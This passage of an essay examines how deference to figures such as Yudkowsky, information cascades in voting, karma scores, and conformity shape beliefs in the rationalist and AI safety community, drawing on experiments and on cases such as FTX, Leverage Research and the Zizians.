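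Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he thought this mattered more than anything on Garfinkel's list. But the shift is strong evidence only if they made up their minds independently. If many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky or his admirers, Ngo is counting the same opinion many times. Garfinkel notes, however, that many researchers had abandoned the idea of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities, which was central to Yudkowsky's early case, so any deference to him didn't stop them from rejecting it.

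Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought exact probabilities mattered more than Ngo allowed, at least to people who have to make decisions now. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, roughly the figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, then work to stop pandemics from causing extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, that work matters in more than half of futures.

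Ngo answered with an example in which Yudkowsky gives the key claims behind his research a 90% chance of being right and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. That is about twice Ngo's 10%, a difference he considers small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI safety research. The same weighting would make a large difference in Shah's pandemic example, where the two views differ by a factor of thousands.

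Ngo's broader advice was to defer to whole worldviews instead of averaging opinions one question at a time. A commenter under *Ingroup Deference* shows why the method matters. Suppose you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, but experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. If you work out each view's expected value first, you get $900 and $10, which average to $455. The first method goes wrong because it misses that the same person is more optimistic about both the odds and the payoff.

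### MIRI's plan to build the AI itself

Yudkowsky influenced strategy as well as forecasts. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, assuming it would have good values by default. He later gave up that assumption and planned for MIRI or a similar group to build a "Friendly" AI, one with goals that are good for humanity, and use it to change the world. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, has argued against this second plan since 2004. Dai (2025) argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that it was a bad plan even given what people knew around 2013.

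Dai's main objection is that a small team, working fast and in secret, could easily overlook dangers. It would have had to settle hard philosophical questions about values with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. He compares this with cryptography, where researchers publish their security proofs for everyone to attack and still sometimes find, years later, that a "provably secure" system isn't secure. The team would also have exposed everyone in the world to the risk without their consent.

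Only some of this is hindsight. In 2004 Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing for ways to enhance human intelligence. He admits that his present arguments use a concept he didn't have then, "illegible" safety problems, which decision-makers can't easily see or understand, but the general worry about hidden traps is older than that concept.

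People disagree about how firm the plan was, and Dai's evidence is only suggestive. He originally wrote that MIRI meant its AI "to take over the world", then softened this to "world-altering" after discussing it with two other members. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he said MIRI would have spent any extra money it received in 2016 on the plan. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai said he could find no clear retraction, and that a former employee had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards building advanced AI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had largely moved to a narrower goal, an AI that would perform one decisive task.

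Ngo defends MIRI mainly by arguing that its plan failed gracefully. MIRI meant to develop a theory of intelligent agents before building anything, so when it failed to develop the theory, it hadn't built anything dangerous. Dai thinks this was partly luck, because MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked. Another commenter doubts that there was a better option, because any project to build superintelligence would have faced the same dangers and somebody was going to try. If so, the plan was less foolish, but a small, secretive team may still have been the wrong one to carry it out.

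Dai asks why so few people argued against the plan at the time. He says that MIRI and its supporters defended the plan by rejecting objections, so the objections never became part of the standard arguments on LessWrong. Deference could explain that, but so could ordinary disagreement, if the supporters considered the objections fairly and found them weak. Dai himself thinks humans are bad at strategy in general, which would produce the same mistakes without deference.

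Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that early safety researchers made a similar mistake when they neglected the possibility that they couldn't make AI safe in time without a long pause in its development. He says those who have since changed their minds should admit the error publicly so that others don't repeat it.

### Declaring deference, or deferring less

*The problem of graceful deference*, published in November 2025 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work for MIRI, gives the clearest first-hand account of hidden deference. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. When people asked why, he explained how it might help people to control an AI's values. He still thinks that explanation is true and useful, but he wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

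Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AI, but thinks that deferring to him did harm. Researchers put too much effort into technical work and too little into persuading everyone not to build dangerous AI, and they made this mistake together because so many of them were following one person.

His remedy is for people to say when they are deferring. Someone who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" can check whether Yudkowsky does, and then argue with his reasons. It is much harder to argue with something that "everyone" seems to believe. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the present consensus that very powerful AI will arrive within ten years comes partly from unstated deference. Clarke had earlier suggested similar wording for timelines, including an admission that one has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust.

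A commenter objected that people should answer a challenge with their best argument, even if something else convinced them, because others can then test that argument. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should give both their best argument and what convinced them.

Declaring deference would largely solve the problem of the ten reports, because the listener would know to count only one. But it wouldn't make anyone work on something different. If ten researchers all study decision theory and admit they are following Yudkowsky, nobody is trying the alternatives. Benson-Tilsen's other suggestion, that people stay open to approaches they wouldn't pursue themselves, addresses that problem better.

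Dai questioned whether people had needed to defer to Yudkowsky in the first place. He listed five strategic errors that he says were obvious even then. In his view, Yudkowsky

- tried to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too;
- believed a small team could win that race even with the extra burden of making its AI safe;
- expected progress on hard problems, including decision theory, to come much sooner than it has;
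- encouraged too much deference by writing very confidently and not pushing back against it;
- concentrated on the danger of AI taking over and neglected other risks.

Dai argued against these errors at the time. He accepts that nobody can be an expert on everything, but he thinks people who were about to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on these questions first.

Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions would take at least a career to master, and that he had been a beginner. He also said that between 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai asked why Yudkowsky could become an expert from scratch when others, who could build on his writings, could not. He suggested that perhaps people had seen that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background and wrongly assumed that he was good at choosing a strategy. Benson-Tilsen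 thought that being good at explaining the background was strong evidence of being good at choosing a strategy. He added that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to make a political solution possible, by building the community.

Benson-Tilsen then banned Dai from commenting on his posts, because he felt that Dai kept treating him as a defender of deference when he had written the whole post to complain about it. He later withdrew his harshest criticism of how Dai had read him. A reader tried to help by suggesting that Dai's point was about deferring to the wrong person, but Benson-Tilsen pointed out that in his first comment, Dai had clearly told people to defer less.

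Dai's 2004 message shows that someone could see problems with the strategy early on, but not that a beginner in 2016 could have worked out that Dai was right and Yudkowsky wrong, when both had thought about the subject for years. Dai's case is much stronger against people who stayed in the field for a decade and never revisited the question. His charge that Yudkowsky did not push back against deference is also open to dispute. Garfinkel, who has his own criticisms of Yudkowsky, says that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often expressed concern that they do so too much.

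Dai also asked what had caused people to defer and to miss the mistakes. Benson-Tilsen said that wanting to defer is human nature, partly because it keeps people in step with their group, and that he had felt obliged to defer less because MIRI was paying him. He called the question of why people missed the mistakes a good one, but off-topic. One person's memories couldn't have answered it.

### Deferring to one's own group

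People may also defer to the community as a whole. The economist Philip Trammell long held that effective altruists should give one another's opinions no more weight than anyone else's on disputed questions. Otherwise, he says in *Ingroup Deference*, they risk becoming an echo chamber like the one that convinced environmentalists that nuclear power is more dangerous than most experts think.

Members often reply that outsiders haven't studied the arguments, but Trammell doesn't think this is enough to dismiss outsiders' disagreement. Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for decades, which is a reason to take his fears seriously. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, knows that an expert is so worried and still disagrees, which is also evidence. Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments for Sikhism best, yet few outsiders would defer to them about whether it is true.

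Trammell now allows an exception. You can give your own group extra weight if you know that it came to an unusual belief by learning something, rather than starting out with it. In his example, half the people are sceptics, who initially give a claim a 1/3 chance, and half are enthusiasts, who give it 1/2. One of them, A, does some research, which has a 1/10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6 in the probability, a 1/10 chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of showing nothing. Afterwards A gives the claim a 1/2 chance.

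A may be a sceptic who found supporting evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing. Research finds nothing eight times as often as it supports the claim, so an outsider who doesn't know A's starting view should consider the second case eight times as likely. There is then a 1/9 chance that A found supporting evidence, which would justify raising the probability of the claim by 1/6, so the outsider should raise it by 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54. This takes a sceptical outsider only from 33% to 35%. A friend who knows that A began as a sceptic should add the full 1/6, which takes a sceptical friend from 33% to 50% and an enthusiastic one from 50% to 67%. A friend who knows that A was always an enthusiast should not change their estimate.

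Trammell applies the rule to three of the community's unusual beliefs. He gives its members' views slightly more weight than other people's on extinction from AI, because some changed their minds after research, although many were worried before there was much research to read. He gives their views much more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks many began with ordinary expectations and were persuaded by evidence. He gives their views less weight on polyamory, because he doubts they have thought harder about relationships than other people.

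The rule depends on people knowing how their group came to its beliefs, and members may well remember more research and less enthusiasm than there was. A critic in the comments argues that effective altruists are open to science-fiction possibilities by temperament, and that some of those possibilities have come true, so perhaps their starting assumptions deserve some trust. Trammell answers that outsiders can see this record too, and that members need a reason to think they are interpreting it better. But outsiders may not have looked at it. The AI Digest group's good forecasts of AI progress in 2025 give the critic some support.

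### Is it rational to defer anyway?

The philosopher Neil Levy gives a much more general defence of deference in his book *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He argues that people know so much because they copy one another. Children copy even apparently pointless steps, which other apes tend to skip, and so they pick up useful practices that nobody could have invented alone. Levy concludes that it is rational to defer without much questioning to the authorities one's community recognises, even when they turn out to be wrong. Novices can easily see who counts as an expert, but they can't judge which of two experts has the better argument, and they will usually do worse if they try.

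Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, reply that Levy's view makes it too easy to be rational. They imagine a member of a doomsday cult whose leader has named the date the world will end. When the date passes, the leader says it will really happen in a year. The follower can't check the leader's astronomy but can see that the story doesn't add up, and surely ought to stop deferring. They also point out that Levy's own examples include colonial explorers who trusted only their own experts and ignored the dietary knowledge of indigenous people, which would have saved their lives.

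Their other objection is that a group needs some members who question its beliefs, like the doctors who kept prescribing the unpopular treatment. One more questioner helps a lot when most members defer, but if everyone is already questioning everything, the group may gain more from someone who accepts a settled result and builds on it. Levy can still say that deferring is sensible for most people on most subjects, but a field in which nearly everyone defers would have no good way to find out that its authorities were wrong.

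His defence also works less well for a community like this one. University students can easily tell who the professors are, and professors have usually had to satisfy other experts. A newcomer to LessWrong has fewer signs of expertise to go by, and Yudkowsky has no conventional credentials. But the newcomer can see whom other people already respect. If newcomers choose authorities that way, the people who became influential first will keep gaining followers, whether or not anyone has checked their reasoning.

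## Votes, visible opinions and copying

People may also copy one another even when nobody is especially respected. If they choose one at a time and can see earlier choices, the first few choices can determine the rest. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. Something similar could happen on LessWrong, where readers can see a post's score before they vote on it.

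### How a group locks in a wrong answer

An information cascade occurs when people copy earlier choices and so stop revealing what they themselves know. It differs from deference to a thinker like Yudkowsky in that the influence comes from going first rather than from reputation, and the same people in a different order might have settled on the opposite answer.

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Suppose readers take turns saying whether an argument is sound, and at the start it is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each reader forms a private impression, which is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier readers' verdicts but not their impressions. Everyone reasons perfectly and wants to be right.

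The first reader can only go by her own impression, so her verdict reveals it. If the second reader's impression agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either answer. If we assume that he then goes with his own impression, his verdict reveals it too.

Copying begins as soon as one side leads by two verdicts. If the first two readers both said "sound", the third knows of two impressions in favour and has at most one against, so she should say "sound" whatever she thinks of the argument. The fourth reader then learns nothing from her verdict, so he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. If the first two readers disagreed, their impressions cancel out and the third relies on her own.

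The first two readers are both right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the other 42% they cancel out, and the next two readers face the same odds. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

If 100 readers gave their verdicts independently, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 questions. The cascade does much worse because it uses only three or four people's impressions on average, however many people join later. It also starts quickly, and only about 1% of groups would get through ten readers without one.

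In the 1992 paper, people settle ties by flipping a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. The coin flip sometimes hides the second reader's impression from later readers. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that a little overconfidence can therefore help. A second reader who trusts himself slightly too much always sticks to his own impression in a tie, so everyone after him makes better decisions on average.

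A slightly better-informed first reader has the opposite effect. The second reader should then copy her even when his own impression differs, and so should everyone after him. The whole group then relies on one impression and is wrong almost 30% of the time. Respect for an expert and copying can make each other worse in this way. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped the junior judges from following the senior ones.

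Two matching verdicts justify 84% confidence, and a hundred more that copy them add no evidence. Perfect reasoners would know this, so one new piece of public evidence can be enough to make them start using their own judgment again. This makes cascades fragile, unlike conformity that a group enforces by punishing dissenters. Real people may be harder to sway because they may treat the copied verdicts as new evidence.

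The model depends on people seeing each other's verdicts without the reasons, and having only a few verdicts to choose from. If everyone could see the impressions behind the verdicts, the group would eventually reach the right answer. Exact probabilities would also help, because a reader with doubts could say 80% after the previous reader said 84%, and the difference would reveal the doubts. LessWrong's comments and forecasts therefore protect better against cascades than its votes do.

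### What one early vote does

A comment may have a high score because it is good or because it had a lucky start. MIT News explains that these are hard to tell apart just by watching votes come in. To separate them, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), randomly gave 101,281 comments on a news discussion site an up vote, a down vote or no vote over five months. The site, which they did not name, worked much like Reddit.

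Science News' *Online 'likes' multiply themselves* reports that when researchers gave a comment an up vote, the first person to see it was 32% more likely to rate it positively. These comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than comments the researchers left alone. Down votes from the researchers made no lasting difference on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the down votes and others corrected them, so the two reactions cancelled out. He also found little sign that the added votes had attracted a different type of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

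This is good evidence that early votes sway later ones, but the effect is much milder than the cascade in the model. A 25% increase raises a score of 8 to 10. Most readers evidently kept some judgment of their own, since otherwise the added down votes would have left the comments that received them with low scores.

The effect also depended on the subject. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, quotes the finding that readers followed earlier up votes on politics, business, and culture and society. The researchers could not detect the effect on economics, information technology or general news. Posts about AI risk are partly technical and partly political, so it is hard to guess whether they would show the effect.

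The same post points out that the news site did not sort comments by popularity, so the experiment measured only how a visible score changes readers' opinions. On a site that ranks by score, an early upvote also brings in more readers, who can add votes even if the score doesn't sway them. LessWrong ranks posts partly by score and gives established users' votes more weight, so early votes could matter more there than on the news site.

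### When seeing other people's answers helps

Members of the community also share numerical estimates, such as the year they expect very powerful AI. Two well-known experiments had conflicting results on whether seeing others' estimates makes a crowd less accurate.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 Swiss students into groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for getting close. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

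When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate became hardly any more accurate. The true answer often ended up near the edge of the group's range or outside it, yet the students became more confident. Someone who asked such a group for advice could easily mistake its close agreement for a sign that it knew the answer.

The word "undermine" in the paper's title is a little too strong, though, because of a mathematical identity that the paper itself uses. If errors are squared, then

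error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. The average is 110, with a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the diversity is 900. If the two people then move to 100 and 120, the average is still 110, but the average individual error has dropped to 200. So if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the typical member must have become more accurate. Later analyses of the Swiss data confirmed that this had happened.

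Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that seeing other people's answers can also make a group more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the calories in a plate of food, and placed those who would see other people's answers in networks of 40. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person had far more than the rest. People made a guess, then twice saw the average guess of those they were connected to and revised their own. The equal networks became more accurate. The networks with a dominant member were as likely to get worse as to get better, because the result depended on whether that person was right.

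A group's average can improve if people who know more change their minds less. Suppose the true answer is 100, an expert guesses 100 and a novice guesses 40, so the average is 70. If the expert then moves a tenth of the way towards the novice, to 94, and the novice moves halfway towards the expert, to 70, the average rises to 82. On AI risk, this would work only if the most stubborn people were also the best informed, which nobody has shown.

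Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Swiss experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) give a different explanation in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these, and found that the best network depends on people's first guesses. When the guesses roughly followed a bell curve, groups did better if everyone had equal influence. When a few guesses were wildly high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, since a dominant member picked at random is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. Forecasts of AI timelines often include a few very late dates, but this is only a weak argument for having a dominant forecaster, because a group can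 also limit the damage from extreme guesses by taking the median.

In all these experiments, people answered once on their own before they saw what anyone else thought. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt, tests what happens when people see others' answers before giving their own. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers, one person at a time. In the appendix's results for the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 when people could not see earlier answers and 160 times out of 200 when they could.

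Individuals, however, were right more often when they could see earlier answers. The cascade model has the same trade-off, in which copying can be sensible for each reader but bad for the forum. In the model, someone who joins late and copies is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% alone. But the majority is also right only 84% of the time, when it could almost always be right if nobody copied.

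Frey and van de Rijt then ran the experiment online with groups of 100 (*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, EUI, 2020). The groups eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones an early wrong majority was still there after all 100 people had answered. This is worrying for the rationalist and AI safety community because it specialises in difficult questions.

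But independent answers help only if people are more likely to be right than wrong. On questions that most people got wrong alone, the majority in groups of 100 was right 30% of the time when people saw earlier answers and 9% when they didn't. An early correct answer may have made some people reconsider. If most newcomers have mistaken ideas about AI, they could benefit from seeing what others have already concluded.

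The order in which people think and share their views therefore matters a great deal. A forecasting survey that collects everyone's answers before publishing any of them preserves the independent information, and a discussion afterwards can improve on those answers. On LessWrong, by contrast, readers can usually see the running vote total before they have made up their minds.

### What a high score on LessWrong means

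Wei Dai's opening comment in the argument about deference under *The problem of graceful deference* reached 31 karma from 15 votes, and a reader took this as a sign that others found it valuable. Dai warned that this might be a mistake. Somebody had given the comment a strong upvote almost immediately, which put it in the Popular Comments section of the front page, where people may have upvoted it without reading the surrounding discussion. Dai's warning is more believable because it went against his own interest, but he could not know what score the comment would have reached without the early vote.

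There is little systematic evidence. Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes an informal test of whether a mindless positive or negative first comment changed an article's karma. The effect looked medium to large, but the data did not fit the assumptions of the statistical test, so there may have been no effect. Another user proposed a bet and offered to write a script to settle it, which would vote on comments at random and check whether the scores still differed five days later. Someone accepted the bet and added that they would support banning him for running the script.

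LessWrong's annual review offers another check, since members vote on how well older posts have held up. In one review, the correlation between a post's karma and its review votes was 0.355, or 0.425 without one outlier, a post that one user said people had voted down because of who wrote it. Karma could therefore account for only about 13 to 18% of the variation in review votes.

One reader thought the relationship was reasonably clear up to about 150 karma and much vaguer above that, and saw this as weak evidence of cascades. Very popular posts may have kept gaining votes simply because they were popular. But a post can also score highly because it is timely or funny, and then matter less a year later. The correlation would also be lower than for the site as a whole if the review mostly covered posts that people already liked. On the other hand, reviewers may remember which posts were popular,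 which would make karma look like a better guide than it is.

Famous authors may also get extra votes because of their fame. An analysis of LessWrong comments found that Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander received more upvotes for longer comments, almost in proportion to length. For the ten most active contributors of the previous month, extra length brought only a small increase. Readers may be more patient with famous writers, or those two may have more to say when they write at length. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing readers the same comment under different names.

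Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, has asked readers not to treat karma as a strong sign of good reasoning. He said on the Effective Altruism Forum that once or twice a month he saw a fairly popular post whose argument was clearly wrong, in a way its author could have noticed using what they already knew. He listed examples from that forum and LessWrong. He said readers could rely on karma more if he corrected every such post, but he didn't have the time.

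This is one expert's opinion, and we don't know how many popular posts he read and found sound. Shah thought that people upvote bad arguments mostly because they don't notice the mistakes, while another user suspected that they do it when they like the conclusions. Shah's evidence was that a post's karma sometimes began to fall after he pointed out its mistakes. If he is right, many voters are willing to change their minds but need somebody to check the argument. The falling karma also fits the model's prediction that a little public evidence can break a cascade, though it could instead mean that later readers had different tastes.

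### The case for keeping votes

Karma can be a useful filter even if it measures truth poorly. Nobody can read everything on LessWrong, and without votes readers would have to choose posts some other way, such as by looking for authors they have heard of. In an experiment with online music markets, researchers let separate groups of people download songs while seeing which ones were popular in their own group, and different songs became hits in different groups. Haldar, in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen. If karma works similarly, readers can use it to avoid the worst posts but can't assume that a post with 200 points is better than one with 80.

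Votes also reward people for writing. Most forum posts earn their authors no money, but a rising score at least shows that somebody read the post and liked it. *Meta* was written by someone who had strongly opposed scoring comments but largely changed their mind after seeing how well LessWrong's users did it. Alternatives to voting can also produce cascades. Journal referees usually read a submission without seeing one another's reports, which protects their independence, but the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the submission. This should make the referee more inclined to reject it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections will be more inclined still.

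LessWrong's separate agreement votes solve part of the problem. They give an unpopular but well-argued comment a better chance of staying visible, and they let authors see whether readers disagreed with their conclusion or disliked the comment itself.

However, posts don't have agreement votes, and where these votes exist, they don't stop copying. The agreement score is also a running total that later voters can see. It shows directly what other people think is true, so it could even start a cascade about the claim itself. Agreement votes also don't help when readers overlook a mistake, because those readers will mark the argument as both good and correct.

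Users who replied to Shah suggested rewarding people for giving reasons. One proposed that a vote should count two or three times as much if the voter also leaves a comment, and another proposed a $1,000 prize for any comment that earns more karma than the post it criticises. Either idea could bring out more of what readers privately know, which a cascade hides. However, voters could easily abuse the extra weight by leaving empty comments. The prize could encourage people to attack popular posts with clever put-downs, since the voters who missed a post's mistake would also choose the winner.

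## Conformity and the wish to belong

People who copy a vote or defer to an expert usually assume that someone else knows something they don't. People also conform, which means they go along with a group regardless of the evidence because they want it to accept them. Conformity could make a community that prizes independent thought sound more united than it is. One prominent member of the community suspects that conformity has led to fraud and violence in small groups.

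### Complying and believing

Some people who conform say what their friends want to hear but still disagree in private, while others come to believe what they say. A group whose members privately disagree can change course quickly once somebody speaks up, but if they have all come to believe, nobody is left to speak up. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the same people again when nobody else will learn their answers.

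In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people had to either give an obviously correct answer or agree with peers who had all given a wrong one. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) reports that they went along with the group about 30% of the time. It also cites a later experiment in which people conformed less when the researchers called the task important and paid for correct answers. On hard tasks, the same conditions made people conform more, presumably because those who were unsure hoped that the others could help them. Questions about AI risk are both hard and important, so caring about the answer may not stop people from going along with the group.

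When people misstate their opinions to fit in, they can also change what others believe. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes a model by Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner in which people shade their stated opinions towards the group's, and everyone then averages their own true belief with what others have said. Suppose Ann thinks a disaster has a 20% chance of happening but says 50% to fit in. Bob thinks 30%, gives her stated opinion as much weight as his own, and moves to 40%. If Ann had been honest, he would have moved to 25%. Bob ends up with a higher estimate than either of them believed at the start, even though he isn't trying to please anyone.

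### Habryka's model

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023), written after FTX collapsed in 2022, he tried to explain why some effective altruists and rationalists had behaved in extreme or immoral ways. Besides FTX, he had in mind Leverage Research, a psychology research group that drifted into the occult, and the people around a blogger called Ziz LaSota, whom the press calls the Zizians.

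Habryka thinks that about 90% of people would adopt extreme beliefs, or even take part in extreme violence, if their social surroundings rewarded it. People rarely think of leaving a bad group, even when a few weeks of effort would find them a better one. Most people behave normally because groups that demand extreme behaviour tend to make enemies or destroy themselves, which leaves mostly moderate groups to belong to. On this view, the wish to fit in makes most people boring and a few people dangerous. A group becomes dangerous in steps:

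1. A fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or helping as many people as possible.
2. Members gain status by visibly living up to the standard, and a vague consensus decides who belongs.
3. Members who feel insecure, or who are competing for something scarce, signal their devotion harder and harder, often at great cost to themselves.
4. Members who don't want to keep up leave.
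5. The people who remain are more devoted on average, so the standard rises and the race continues.

The departure of moderates is called evaporative cooling, because a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. Suppose five members have devotion scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and anyone more than 2.5 points below the average leaves. The average is 6, so the member with a score of 2 leaves. The average rises to 7, so the member with a score of 4 leaves too, and the average rises to 8. The group is now more extreme, although nobody in it has changed. This is a selection effect, and conformity is involved only when the remaining members push themselves to meet the higher standard.

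Intelligent members don't necessarily prevent this. Each member has to guess the group's standard, which is whatever everyone thinks everyone else thinks it is. If ten colleagues all consider it pointless to work until midnight, but each believes the other nine admire it, all ten may stay late. Habryka thinks that people in this position do whatever looks vaguely devoted, even if it makes no sense on reflection, so a group can act less sensibly than its average member would alone. He suggests surveys as a partial remedy, because the ten colleagues would learn that they agree.

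Habryka gives the whole hypothesis no more than a 50% chance of explaining these cases and says he might be "really confused about the whole topic". In its favour, he notes that Yudkowsky described something similar more than ten years earlier, before the community had produced many such groups, so the idea wasn't invented to fit them.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, with money and staff from effective altruism, and started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. A jury later convicted him of defrauding customers and investors of billions of dollars. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2026 (Associated Press, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

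Habryka believes the companies repeatedly drove out anyone who wasn't "extremely hardcore", which kept everyone else insecure. The best-documented departure was from Alameda in April 2018, before FTX existed. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, four executives asked Bankman-Fried to step down, and when he refused, they resigned along with about half of the 30 employees. He then rebuilt the firm with a small group of close allies.

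The departures from Alameda resemble evaporative cooling but don't quite fit Habryka's model, because the people who left weren't less devoted to doing good. They objected to missing accounts and to what they saw as Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, and several warned leaders of effective altruism about him. Alameda lost many of its most careful people, which could have made fraud easier by removing those who would have asked questions.

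The FTX fraud may have had little to do with fitting in. David Mathers, a commenter under Habryka's post, suggested that the motive was just greed and that probably only a handful of people knew. Employees who didn't know about the fraud can't have gone along with it to win approval. Another commenter had the impression that Bankman-Fried wasn't very insecure. Habryka suspects, but isn't confident, that leaders feel even more pressure to conform than followers do, because more people care what leaders believe.

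### Leverage Research

For Asterisk, the rationalist Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups like these. The interviewees who knew Leverage said that no single person was to blame. Its researchers developed a theory of how people's goals and beliefs fit together, and used it to "debug" one another in sessions that could last hours. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be kept awake by panic attacks from her own sessions. The researchers began to talk of "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many came to take the occult seriously.

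Habryka's model explains this kind of pressure among equals well. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals and even to handle their mail, so they had a lot to lose by falling out with it. But Leverage disliked firing people and instead moved those who fitted in badly between research groups. Brennan thinks it kept some people who should have left because the theory was harming them or they were harming others, which is close to the opposite of evaporative cooling.

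Within Leverage, groups with practical goals, such as one that worked on a cryptocurrency, tended to stay healthier than groups that spent ten hours at a time examining their members' minds. If the wish to belong was strong throughout the organisation, it can't explain this difference by itself. Practical work is a good candidate for the missing explanation because it can visibly fail.

Benton House, an early rationalist group house, is further evidence for the same conclusion. One resident, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined, and he got himself out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. He was insecure and held himself to an extremely demanding standard, but he learned to program, became less depressed and now works as a programmer.

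### The group around LaSota

Investigators have linked six deaths since 2022 to LaSota's circle: a California landlord and a member of the group who died in an earlier attack on him, a couple in Pennsylvania, and a US border agent and another member in a Vermont shootout. In February 2026, seven members were in jail and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. In June, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, the Pennsylvania couple, which she denies. LaSota rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to her lawyers (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings, and she has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge (Moise, 2026,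 *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*).

Habryka thinks his model fits this group in detail. In his view, insecure people found a place to belong and then went to extremes to prove their devotion. But much less is known about how this group works than about how Leverage did. Brennan calls any account of the group's inner workings speculative, because it has no former members and its members tend to cut off their old friends.

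Brennan's interviewees blamed the group's beliefs more than its social pressure. For years its members had argued for an unusual version of decision theory on which one should always escalate when threatened. Habryka had named the rarity of lone extremists as one of his model's main predictions. Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering the landlord, fits this prediction especially badly, since he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. A single exception doesn't refute the prediction, and a reader can also long to belong to a group he has never met. But if solitary reading can count as social pressure, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the model.

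The interviewees may also overstate the role of beliefs. People who pride themselves on reasoning may prefer to say that an argument led them astray rather than that they wanted friends. Brennan acknowledges that many academics who study abusive groups treat the beliefs mainly as rationalisations. The two causes can also work together, since isolation makes a strange argument seem more plausible by removing the people who would have objected.

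### Cult ingredients, strange ideas and ordinary churchgoers

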